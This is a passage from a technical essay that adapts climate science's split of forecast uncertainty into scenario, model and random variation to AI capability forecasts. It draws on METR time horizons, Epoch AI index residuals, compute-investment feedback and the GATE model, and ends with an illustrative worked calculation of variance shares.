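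The models would also have to forecast the same quantity. Milestone dates are hard to compare because forecasters define the milestones differently, and some simulations take decades to reach one or never do. A few such simulations can account for most of the variance, as Lifland's 90th percentile of 2070 suggests. Capability at fixed dates, such as the ends of 2028 and 2031, would be easier to compare. The August version of the AI Futures Model already converts effective compute into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the proportional model could produce one with a similar conversion.

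Forecasters should run every model on every compute path, because models may differ in the predicted effect of a policy as well as in the starting forecast. For example, a compute cap should cause a larger delay in a model where compute for experiments severely limits progress than in one where AI labour can compensate. Median delays from a single model cannot show how the policy's effect depends on the model. Each team should also publish its full set of simulations, since two models with the same median can give very different chances of rapid progress.

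Running the comparison in two rounds would help identify the source of any disagreement. In one, teams would use their own parameters. In the other, they would all use the same values for the disputed quantities their models share, such as the current coding uplift, so any remaining differences would come mainly from the models' structure. All teams would need the same cut-off date for evidence, because forecasts made just before and just after METR's report would differ even if the models were identical.

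The organisers could also ask each team to fit its model to data up to 2023 and then run it with the actual compute for later years. This would test how well the model predicts the effects of compute, separately from how well it predicts investment. It would be a fairly weak test, since compute growth never slowed sharply in that period and the modellers already know what happened.

Finally, the organisers would need to record which models share authors, code, data or parameters, and give closely related models less weight. The AI Futures Project's five November methods, ronbodkin's variant and the runs by Gould and Bostock would then together count as little more than one model. The proportional model would count separately, although it too relies on METR's time horizon.

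## Estimating the random variation in AI progress

Random variation is the spread in AI progress that would remain if the compute path and the relationship between compute and capability were fixed. It is the counterpart of internal variability in the climate. It includes luck in training runs and the timing of discoveries, because these change what AI systems can do, but not errors in benchmarks, which change only the measurements.

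A developer may have a model for months before the public can use it. A forecast of the best public model should therefore allow for release timing, but a forecast of capability inside companies should not. Measurement error matters when the forecast is about a published score, such as METR's next time horizon estimate.

### Repeated training runs

Training an AI model involves random choices, such as the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Training the same model again with a new seed is the closest equivalent to rerunning a climate model from slightly different initial conditions.

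Averages over many benchmarks hardly change between random seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds gave average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.1 points for a 1.6-billion-parameter model. That figure is probably too low, because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data for the last 10%.

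Narrower abilities vary more between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) describes a speech recognition model trained with six seeds. The error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings like those used in training, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when every run used the data in the same order. *PolyPythias* (2025) found mostly consistent training across ten runs at each of five smaller sizes, with a few outliers.

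Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, can be less predictable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times and found a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points across the runs. That was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that it tested. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

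These models are far smaller than frontier models, which cost too much to train repeatedly just to measure luck. METR's chart of Anthropic's models provides an indirect clue. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out two internal models that seem to share their pretraining with public ones. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about three weeks of progress. Anthropic may have deliberately improved one model in each pair, so luck could account for much less of the difference.

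### Residuals around the frontier trend

For the frontier as a whole, forecasters can treat deviations from a smooth trend as random variation, as the first climate studies did. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, set records on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI fits a straight line to these models that rises by 14 points a year.

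The residuals from this line have a standard deviation of 1.16 points, which is about one month of progress. GPT-5 Pro is furthest below the line, by 2.15 points, and o1 is furthest above it, by 1.65 points.

Some of this scatter is measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the scores imply an average error of about 1.5 points, which is more than the total scatter. This can happen if the models share much of their error, because a shared error moves the whole line without changing the scores' distances from it. We therefore cannot subtract the measurement error to find the real variation, which could be much less than a month. Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index and its uncertainty, so newer scores may give a different result.

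The residuals could also be too small. They include only models that set records, which leaves out disappointing ones. As with the climate curves, the fitted line also absorbs any swing that lasts as long as the period covered by the data.

The dates of the same 13 models give an estimate of release timing. Records came 53 days apart on average, but the gaps ranged from 16 to 104 days. Between records, the best public score stays flat while the trend line keeps rising. On a randomly chosen day in this period, the latest record was 32 days old on average, with a standard deviation of 24 days. At 14 points a year, 24 days is worth about 0.9 points. If release timing is independent of the residuals, the variances add:

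1.16² + 0.9² ≈ 2.2

The combined standard deviation is about 1.5 points, or five to six weeks of progress. The latest record is usually several weeks old, so a forecaster predicting the best public score on a given date should also subtract about a month of progress from the trend line. The lag can be longer. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, released in June, still had the highest score, and the trend line had risen 2.7 points above it.

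### Measurement error in time horizons

Measurement error is much larger for time horizons. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12.5 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months.

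METR calculates an interval by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks within those families, and the model's attempts at each task, then re-estimating the time horizon each time. The choice of tasks contributes most to the uncertainty, because few tasks in the set are long enough to challenge the newest models. Repeating the same tasks would reduce the uncertainty less than adding new ones. For example, METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, so its results varied between attempts only on the rest.

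METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares several sources of error in the 50% time horizon.

| Source of error | Effect for recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the set | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the curve linking task length to success | Reasonable alternatives lower the estimate by up to 35% |
| Using only private tasks | Little change for most models, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
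| Errors in the human task times | Correcting them might lower the estimate by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

METR's intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for errors in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included those errors, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. But an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, which is one reason the trend is more certain than any single time horizon estimate.

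The size of the residuals also depends on a model's time horizon. Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so in this range a small difference in capability produces a large difference in time horizon. Residuals for models from 2023 and 2024, when time horizons were in this range, would therefore exaggerate the real variation.

### Telling noise from a change of pace

Climate scientists can estimate random variation by running a climate model a hundred times, but AI progress has only one history, produced by a few companies over a short period. If several AI models in a row beat the trend, that may be luck or the start of a faster trend, and the two look the same at first.

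The faster growth of time horizons since 2024 raised this problem. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's measurements show a trend over years but not over shorter periods. Even the intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the newer model was clearly better.

The trend since 2019 implied that AI time horizons would reach slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might have accelerated, Cotra set a higher median forecast in January of 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By November, the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, which was already near the 80th percentile.

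Later analyses supported the view that the change was real. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* compared a single line with a broken one, using a test that penalises the broken line for its extra parameters. The broken line still fitted better, including in thousands of repeat tests that each left out a random 20% of the models. The result therefore does not depend on a few models, but it could still come from a fault in METR's method that affects them all.

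Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four measures of capability, using early data to predict later results. Three measures showed acceleration. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall, but several other accelerating curves did almost as well. The three measures all concentrate on programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark with tight limits on attempts and tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

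The date of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024 for the index and October 2024 for time horizons. These estimates assume a sudden change, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that real accelerations may be more gradual.

Mistaking a change of pace for noise inflates the estimate of random variation. If we fit one line to all 18 models that set a record on Epoch AI's index from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the standard deviation of the residuals is 3.2 points, compared with 1.16 for the reasoning models alone. This makes the variance almost eight times as large. More than half of that variance comes from GPT-4, which scored 9 points above the line.

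When data are scarce, random variation makes a change of pace hard to detect. With four records in six months and residuals of 1.16 points, the 95% margin of error for the annual pace is about 6 points either way, so a forecaster could not reliably tell a pace of 14 points a year from one of 9. With eight records in a year, the margin falls to about 2.5 points. Any slowdown would therefore take time to confirm. *METR time horizons* expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but time horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026.

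### Where breakthroughs belong

The arrival of reasoning models affected AI progress more than ordinary random variation does. In September 2024, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above its line for other models, four times the standard deviation of the residuals. The pace also rose from 6 to 14 points a year. If reasoning models had arrived a year later and nothing else had changed, the index in mid-2026 would have been about 8 points lower.

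One argument for counting such a breakthrough as random variation is that nobody can predict its date. Two histories with the same compute and researchers could have the same discovery in different years. On this view, the timing of a discovery is random in the same way as the timing of an El Niño.

But unlike an El Niño, which ends, a useful method stays in use. Response models also differ in how often breakthroughs happen and whether more compute brings them sooner. Evidence could in principle settle those questions, which is a reason to count breakthroughs as model uncertainty. The historical record provides little evidence of how often they happen. If they occur independently at a constant rate, a single breakthrough in the 3.2 years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 is compatible with rates from one every 128 years to 1.7 a year (the 95% interval).

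The best solution is to separate random variation from model uncertainty. Forecasters can do this by including breakthroughs at random dates in each response model and running it many times on the same compute path. Differences between runs of one model reflect random variation, and differences between the averages of different models reflect model uncertainty.

Suppose that one model assumes 0.1 breakthroughs a year and another assumes 0.5, and that each breakthrough adds 5 points to the index. Over five years, the models expect 0.5 and 2.5 breakthroughs. For independent events at a constant rate, the variance of the number equals the expected number. The average variance within the models is therefore:

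5² × (0.5 + 2.5)/2 = 37.5

The models' average gains from breakthroughs are 2.5 and 12.5 points, so the variance between them is 25, which brings the total variance from breakthroughs to 62.5. To see the effect on the shares, suppose that the scenarios and the models' other disagreements each have a variance of 100, and ordinary random variation has a variance of 2.

| Treatment of breakthroughs | Scenario | Model | Random variation |
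|---|---|---|---|
| All random variation | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| All model uncertainty | 38% | 61% | 1% |
| Divided between the two | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Left out | 50% | 50% | 1% |

Random variation is either negligible or almost a quarter of the total uncertainty, depending on how breakthroughs are classified, but the scenario share is the same either way. A forecast from a smooth trend leaves breakthroughs out, which understates the total uncertainty and raises the scenario share from 38% to 50%.

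## When AI capabilities change the compute path

The calculations so far assume a compute path and then estimate what AI systems could do with that much compute. They treat compute as exogenous, an economist's term for something determined outside the calculation. But compute depends partly on AI progress. Companies buy more chips when their AI models sell well and may buy fewer when the models disappoint, and governments may restrict compute if AI becomes dangerous.

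This feedback is the main objection to copying the climate method. A fixed path can still answer a what-if question, such as how capable AI would be in 2031 if a treaty held compute at a certain level. But when forecasters combine every path with every response model, some combinations are unlikely. In one cell of the earlier table of time horizons, spending collapses in 2028 even though compute yields unusually large gains. Investors in that world would have good reason to keep spending, yet the standard calculation gives this cell the same weight as any other.

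Feedback also widens the disagreement between response models. Let *r* be the growth rate of the time horizon divided by that of compute, and *g* the number of times compute doubles in a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute would double 0.7 times a year without any AI progress, and that each doubling of the time horizon leads investors to add another 0.3 doublings of compute. Then:

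*g* = 0.7 + 0.3 × *r* × *g*, which gives *g* = 0.7 / (1 − 0.3*r*)

With feedback, compute doubles once a year if *r* is 1 and 1.43 times a year if *r* is 1.7. If compute doubled once a year in both models, the second model's time horizon would be 11 times as long as the first's after five years. With feedback it would be 141 times as long, because a higher *r* makes compute grow faster as well as increasing the effect of each doubling on the time horizon.

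### How results affect spending

OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that the latest jump came from coding agents, which became good enough for wide use in late 2025. ChatGPT had a similar effect in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, compared with only threefold in 2024.

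Revenue can also grow without further progress, as more people adopt existing AI systems. You and Bye expect it would keep rising for a while even if progress stopped, so a stall in capability might not reduce spending on compute for some time.

Spending on compute has followed revenue only loosely. In 2025, Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute, 1.5 times the $4.5 billion of revenue in its own optimistic projection for the year, as reported by Epoch AI. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, it was spending close to $40 billion a year, only 0.6 times the $65 billion of annualised revenue it had reportedly reached by the end of July. Applying the 2025 ratio to the 2026 revenue would have predicted spending of almost $100 billion. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about equal to its annualised revenue in December.

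The connection is loose partly because companies order compute to match the revenue they expect. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Lenders arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

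Most of this debt, $34.5 billion, pays for Google AI chips that a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits from the deployment of these chips, has agreed to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of the debt, which Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on a smaller part that Broadcom does not back and that is repaid last from Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. A failure at one developer would therefore probably move existing compute to other users before it reduced the world's total.

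OpenAI's recent difficulties show how disappointing results might cut spending. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026) says that revenue has been flat for two months and is almost a fifth below the company's forecast for the quarter, mainly because of the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Technology shares fell in Asia on the news. According to Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026), OpenAI had already cut the target for a funding round in October by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments.

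These reports cover sales, share prices and fundraising but do not mention cancelled chip orders. Investors' confidence may affect OpenAI's compute path more than a weak quarter does. Stan reports that OpenAI's July plan still involved spending $278 billion more than the business brings in. Customers may also have switched to a competitor, in which case the industry's total spending need not fall.

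Alarming capabilities could reduce compute even while revenue is rising. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a small voluntary step, but a government could impose a much stronger limit. Suppose it froze R&D compute as soon as AI systems could complete four-week tasks. If the time horizon is one week at the end of 2026 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a model with a ratio of 1 reaches the limit in mid-2028, after compute has grown fourfold. A model with a ratio of 1.7 reaches it in late 2027, after compute has grown 2.3-fold. In the proportional model, progress then stops, so the two models would agree about capability in 2031 but disagree about the amount of compute, which is the opposite of what happens on a fixed compute path.

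### GATE, a model that chooses its own investment

In Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, investment is endogenous, meaning the model calculates it instead of taking it as an input. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three connected parts.

The first converts investment into effective compute. Money can buy chips or pay for research into better hardware and software. Hardware improvements benefit only newly bought chips, while better software makes every existing chip more useful. Rapid expansion raises the cost of each additional chip.

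The second part converts effective compute into automation. Training compute determines which tasks AI can perform, and the compute left for running AI systems determines how many "digital workers" perform them. The third part combines digital workers with people, machinery and natural resources to calculate economic output. Some of that output pays for the next round of investment, subject to this limit:

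consumption + chips + hardware research + software research + other capital ≤ output

An imaginary planner divides the output among these uses to give households the most valuable consumption over time. The compute path therefore follows from conditions that users of GATE set, such as the compute needed for full automation, the returns to research and how much households value the future. Users can also cap large training runs or tax chips, but they have to add these policies themselves because GATE doesn't simulate governments reacting to dangerous capabilities.

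GATE's planner invests long before AI earns much, because it anticipates the value of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with default settings, the best investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 25 times what Epoch AI expects AI capital spending to be in 2026. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so automating their work even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous sum. GATE also projects world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

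Optional additions make the planner invest more cautiously. One gives the planner several possible curves linking compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but some level off before AI can do every task. As training runs get larger, the planner discards the curves that no longer fit the results and adjusts its investment. In one version, the planner begins with a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and it sees only a tenth of the true effect of research spending. Initial investment then falls from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

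This addition models how results affect investment, but only when the results are good. *GATE* assumes that the true curve always reaches full automation. Doubt can delay spending, but the model never simulates a future in which the doubt proves correct and investment collapses.

Economists have also criticised GATE's basic structure. Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software but wanted it to include taxes, subsidies and other reasons why companies might not invest as the planner does. For example, companies competing for a monopoly might spend too much on research. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. They objected that the shape of the automation curve is arbitrary and that GATE treats every pair of tasks as equally easy to substitute for each other.

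Greenblatt, another reviewer, thought GATE was too conservative because its assumptions effectively leave out superhuman AI. Even GATE's most aggressive preset was slower than Greenblatt's median forecast.

Potlogea and Ho think the gap between the planner's investment and real spending is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they accept that the model may be wrong. Either way, the gap is a serious problem for a compute forecast. GATE shows how the feedback could work, but its planner's investment is a poor predictor of what companies will spend.

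### How climate researchers handle feedback

Emissions also respond to warming and to policy, so feedback alone cannot rule out conditional projections. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) models how public opinion, climate policy, technology and emissions affect one another, and includes eight kinds of feedback. For instance, unusual weather can increase support for climate policy, and clean technologies become cheaper as people use them.

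Data on public opinion, carbon prices and the effect of Sweden's carbon tax constrained 11 of the model's 22 settings, and the other 11 were drawn from plausible ranges. The model was then run 100,000 times, and the results were grouped into five types of future.

| Type of future | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48% | 2.3 °C | Emissions peak in the early 2030s |
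| Aggressive action | 28% | 1.8 °C | Support for policy spreads quickly |
| Technical challenges | 18% | 3.0 °C | Technology for cutting emissions works poorly |
| Delayed recognition | 4% | 3.1 °C | Policy strengthens only after 2040 |
| Little and late | 2% | 3.6 °C | Serious policy waits until after 2080 |

The differences come mostly from society and technology. People's experience of warming appears to have had a fairly small effect on their opinions. In the model's central estimate, the direct effect of warming on the economy is also small, reducing emissions by 3.1% for each degree. The 1.8 °C difference between the hottest and coolest types of future would therefore change emissions by only about 6%. This makes it reasonable for climate scientists to choose emissions first and calculate warming afterwards.

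The evidence is limited because the opinion data cover only nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and some of the model's illustrative runs changed sharply when the model included even a weak effect of weather on opinion. All 100,000 runs used the same physical climate settings, so they cannot show whether people would cut emissions faster if the planet were more sensitive to greenhouse gases. That relationship would most affect the split between scenario and model uncertainty.

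Climate scientists also choose which feedbacks to leave out of a model run. Warming can reduce how much carbon the land and oceans absorb, which leaves more CO₂ in the air and causes further warming. Concentration-driven runs leave out this physical feedback because they set the amount of CO₂ in the air in advance. The emissions-driven runs of most CMIP7 models include it, but they leave out the feedback through politics and the economy because their emissions are set in advance.

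AI forecasters similarly have to choose what to hold fixed. If they fix R&D compute, nothing that happens in the model can change it. If they fix total spending instead, a surge in customers can still take chips away from research. If they fix neither, they need a model of investment.

The feedback is much faster in AI than in climate. Global temperature hardly differs between emissions scenarios for about 25 years, so people would wait that long to see the effect of their choice. AI revenue can respond to a better model within months, and Anthropic's lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion for chips by summer 2027, about 20 months after the company announced its plan. A five-year AI forecast and an 80-year climate projection may therefore both have time for about three rounds of feedback. The larger difference is that the feedback is stronger in AI. A few degrees of warming change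 emissions by several per cent in Moore and colleagues' central estimate, whereas better coding agents helped more than triple the leading developers' revenue in eight months.

Limited chip supply weakens the feedback between AI capabilities and compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could be using much of the world's compute within a few years. Extra revenue would then raise the price of chips more than the number available, at least until manufacturers built new factories.

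### Why the shares depend on the order of calculation

Feedback makes the compute path correlate with the response to compute. To see the effect on the shares, suppose that a high compute path adds 1 to some measure of capability and a low path subtracts 1. An optimistic response model adds 1, and a pessimistic one subtracts 1. Considered separately, the two paths are equally likely, and so are the two models.

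If the path and the response are independent, each has a variance of 1 and the total is 2, so each accounts for half. Now suppose that strong results attract investment, so that the path and the response match three times out of four. The total variance rises to 3. If the path is high, the response is probably optimistic too, so expected capability is 1.5 instead of 1. The path explains a variance of 1.5², or 2.25, which is 75% of the total. Learning the response afterwards explains the remaining 25%. If we start with the response instead, it explains 75% and the path explains 25%.

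Limits on dangerous AI have the opposite effect, because a strong response then tends to come with a low compute path.

| Relationship between path and response | Total variance | Scenario share, path first | Scenario share, response first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Match three times in four | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| Differ three times in four | 1 | 25% | 75% |

The forecasts are identical in both columns, so no further data could show which share is correct. Averaging the two orders gives 50% in every row, but this hides the correlation. Forecasters should report both orders, or report the variance due to the correlation separately.

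### Three ways to make a forecast

Forecasters can condition on a rule instead of a compute path. An investment rule might have developers spend 80% of their revenue on compute, and a policy rule might freeze R&D compute when AI reaches a given capability. Each response model then produces its own compute path. The rule is the scenario, and differences between these paths become part of model uncertainty.

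That part can be large. In Moore and colleagues' results, the modal path and the future with technical challenges have the same climate policy but differ by 0.7 °C. A rule also requires every AI model to calculate revenue or identify dangerous capabilities, and the simple proportional model can do neither. Anthropic's ratio of spending to revenue fell from 1.5 to 0.6 in about a year, which suggests that any fixed investment rule could soon be wrong.

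Another option is to forecast only the period for which companies have already ordered their chips. New results can do little to change total compute in that time, so a fixed path is realistic. However, readers can learn almost nothing about the choice of scenario from such a forecast, because the four illustrative compute paths hardly differ by the end of 2027. Developers can also still move chips between research and customers, which changes R&D compute even if no orders are cancelled.

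Forecasters can also model the feedback and publish a joint forecast, which gives probabilities for compute and capability together. A joint forecast can assign low probabilities to unlikely combinations, but it depends on assumptions about investors and governments, for which there is little evidence. It also has no single scenario share, for the reason given above.

In many of the low-compute simulations in a joint forecast, investment fell after AI disappointed, so selecting those simulations doesn't show what a cap on compute would do. In the example where path and response match three times out of four, expected capability is −1.5 in simulations that happen to have a low path, but it would be −1 if a government imposed the same path regardless of results. To estimate a policy's effect, forecasters need to rerun the model with the compute path fixed, which again gives a conditional projection.

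## Calculating the shares: a worked example

This example calculates each source's share of the uncertainty in an AI forecast. The inputs are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so the resulting shares are not estimates of the real ones.

### The inputs

The outcome is the number of times the time horizon doubles over the next *T* years. Faisal reports a time horizon of about one working week for the best models of November 2026. Six doublings from there would give about 64 working weeks, or a little over a year of work.

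Counting doublings also removes some of the measurement error. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If the first and last time horizons both rose by amounts in this range, the number of doublings would change by at most 0.2.

The response models all use the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues:

doublings of the time horizon = *c* × *X*

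Here *X* is the number of times R&D compute doubles, and *c* is the number of horizon doublings that each compute doubling produces. The rule excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without extra compute, so the example leaves out one of the largest differences between real models.

| Input | Values |
|---|---|
| Compute doublings per year, years 1 and 2 | 1.2 in every scenario, because companies have already ordered the chips |
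| Compute doublings per year, from year 3 | 0.6 (slow), 1.2 (middle) or 1.8 (fast) |
| Response, *c* | 0.8 (weak), 1.2 (medium) or 1.6 (strong) |
| Random variation | Standard deviation of 0.5 doublings |

A rate of 1.2 doublings a year is 2.3-fold growth, close to the 2.5-fold growth in new computing capacity that Epoch AI has measured since 2024. The range of *c* includes the historical ratio of about 1 and comes close to the 1.7 estimated for 2026. The random variation is somewhat larger than the five to six weeks of progress estimated from public models, or about 0.35 doublings at the recent pace.

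Three scenarios and three models give nine combinations, all weighted equally. This treats the compute path and the response as independent, although feedback from AI progress to investment would link them.

### The calculation for year 5

Compute doubles 2.4 times in the first two years and another 1.8, 3.6 or 5.4 times by the end of year 5, so *X* is 4.2, 6 or 7.8. Multiplying *X* by *c* gives the number of horizon doublings in each combination.

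| | Slow | Middle | Fast | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 3.36 | 4.80 | 6.24 | 4.80 |
| Medium response | 5.04 | 7.20 | 9.36 | 7.20 |
| Strong response | 6.72 | 9.60 | 12.48 | 9.60 |
| Scenario mean | 5.04 | 7.20 | 9.36 | 7.20 |

The scenario means differ from the overall mean of 7.2 by −2.16, 0 and 2.16. Scenario uncertainty is the average of the squares:

*S* = (2.16² + 0² + 2.16²) / 3 = 3.11

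The model means differ from 7.2 by −2.4, 0 and 2.4, so model uncertainty is:

*M* = (2.4² + 0² + 2.4²) / 3 = 3.84

If the two effects were additive, a strong response to fast compute growth would produce 7.2 + 2.4 + 2.16 = 11.76 doublings. The figure in the table is 12.48, which is 0.72 higher. All four corners of the table differ from the additive value by 0.72 and the other five cells match it, so the interaction contributes 4 × 0.72² / 9 = 0.23 to the variance. Random variation adds 0.5² = 0.25.

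The total variance is 7.43. Models account for 52% of it, scenarios for 42%, and interaction and random variation for about 3% each.

### How the shares change with the horizon

The same steps give a formula for any year from year 2 onwards. The variance of the three growth rates is 0.24, and the variance of the three values of *c* is 0.1067. Average compute growth is 1.2 doublings a year throughout, so *X* averages 1.2*T*. Scenarios differ only after year 2, which gives:

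- *S* = 1.2² × 0.24 × (*T* − 2)² = 0.3456(*T* − 2)²
- *M* = 0.1067 × (1.2*T*)² = 0.1536*T*²
- interaction = 0.1067 × 0.24 × (*T* − 2)² = 0.0256(*T* − 2)²
- *I* = 0.25

Before year 2, *S* and the interaction are zero, while the formulas for *M* and *I* stay the same.

| Year | Model | Scenario | Interaction | Random variation | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 0.40 |
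| 2 | 71% | 0% | 0% | 29% | 0.86 |
| 3 | 69% | 17% | 1% | 12% | 2.00 |
| 5 | 52% | 42% | 3% | 3% | 7.43 |
| 6 | 47% | 47% | 3% | 2% | 11.72 |
| 10 | 39% | 56% | 4% | 1% | 39.37 |

Random variation is the largest source of uncertainty for the first 15 months. Model uncertainty is then the largest until year 6, when scenario uncertainty overtakes it. Climate scientists found the same order for global temperature, but over a century rather than a decade.

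The share from random variation falls because the other sources keep growing, not because the variation itself shrinks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, makes a related point about long-range forecasts. It starts from a time horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts one-month tasks about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If the true starting horizon were half as long, one-month tasks and every other milestone would arrive 218 days later. If the doubling time were 20% longer, one-month tasks would arrive 349 days later, and more distant milestones would be delayed by more.

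A source's share of the variance also indicates how much resolving that source would reduce the uncertainty. Statisticians call these shares Sobol' indices, and *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) derives them from the law of total variance. In year 5, learning the true value of *c* would remove 3.84 of the 7.43 in variance on average, lowering the standard deviation from 2.7 doublings to about 1.9. Learning the compute path instead would lower it to about 2.1.

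Partial progress achieves much less. Hawkins and Sutton calculated that where internal variability makes up 40 to 60% of the variance, reducing it by a fifth would lower the total variance by 8 to 12%. In the AI example, reducing the year 5 model variance by a fifth would lower the total variance by 10% but narrow the range of outcomes by only about 5%.

### Changing the scenarios, the models or the weights

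Scenario uncertainty overtakes model uncertainty only if the growth rates vary more, relative to their mean, than the values of *c* do. The standard deviation of the growth rates is 41% of their mean, compared with 27% for *c*, so their relative spread is 1.5 times as large. Because the scenarios don't diverge for the first two years, scenario uncertainty equals model uncertainty when 1.5 × (*T* − 2) = *T*, or at *T* = 6.

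The table below changes one input at a time.

| Change | Model share, year 10 | Scenario share, year 10 | When scenarios overtake models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 56% | Year 6 |
| *c* is 0.6, 1.2 or 1.8 | 57% | 36% | Never |
| Later growth is 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5 doublings a year | 71% | 26% | Never |
| Middle scenario has half the weight | 46% | 50% | Year 8.7 |
| Existing orders fix compute for only one year | 34% | 61% | Year 3 |

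Widening the range of *c* makes the models as spread out as the scenarios. Because scenario uncertainty starts later, model uncertainty then stays larger than scenario uncertainty at every horizon.

Halving the range of the scenarios cuts their variance to a quarter. Two people who agree on every response model could therefore disagree about which source of uncertainty is larger in year 10, only because one of them considers growth of 0.6 or 1.8 doublings a year implausible.

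A reversal of this kind has occurred in climate research. For local temperatures in 2045–2054, Lehner and colleagues found that scenarios accounted for an average of 65% of the variance in CMIP5 and models for 26%. In CMIP6, whose models disagree more and whose scenarios start later, the two figures were reversed. The starting date alone can have a large effect. In the row for existing orders, cutting the fixed period from two years to one halves the time before scenarios account for the largest share of the variance.

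Changing the weights has a smaller effect than removing scenarios, but it still moves the crossover by almost three years. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) notes that variance shares may depend on the probability distribution chosen for the inputs even when the order of importance does not. In this example, the order is the same under both sets of weights before year 6 and after year 8.7. Between those years, the order also depends on the weights.

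Yip and colleagues treat the available models and scenarios as the whole set of interest, and they describe their result for scenario uncertainty as "conditional on the choice of scenarios". If analysts instead regarded three models as a random sample from a larger population, they would divide the sum of squares by two rather than three, which would raise the estimated variance by half. If they treated three scenarios the same way, *M* and *S* would rise by the same factor and the crossover would stay at year 6. With seven scenarios, *M* would still rise by half but *S* by only a sixth, so the crossover would come later.

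The choice of simulations can also affect the results. After Yip and colleagues published their method, the statistician Northrop repeated their analysis with all 97,200 ways of choosing two runs for each model and scenario, and the results varied noticeably. In *Reply to "Comments on 'A Simple, Coherent Framework for Partitioning Uncertainty'"*, Yip, Ferro and colleagues checked six of these selections and reached the same main conclusions each time. They also warn that results depend on the design of the experiment when some combinations of model and scenario have more runs than others.

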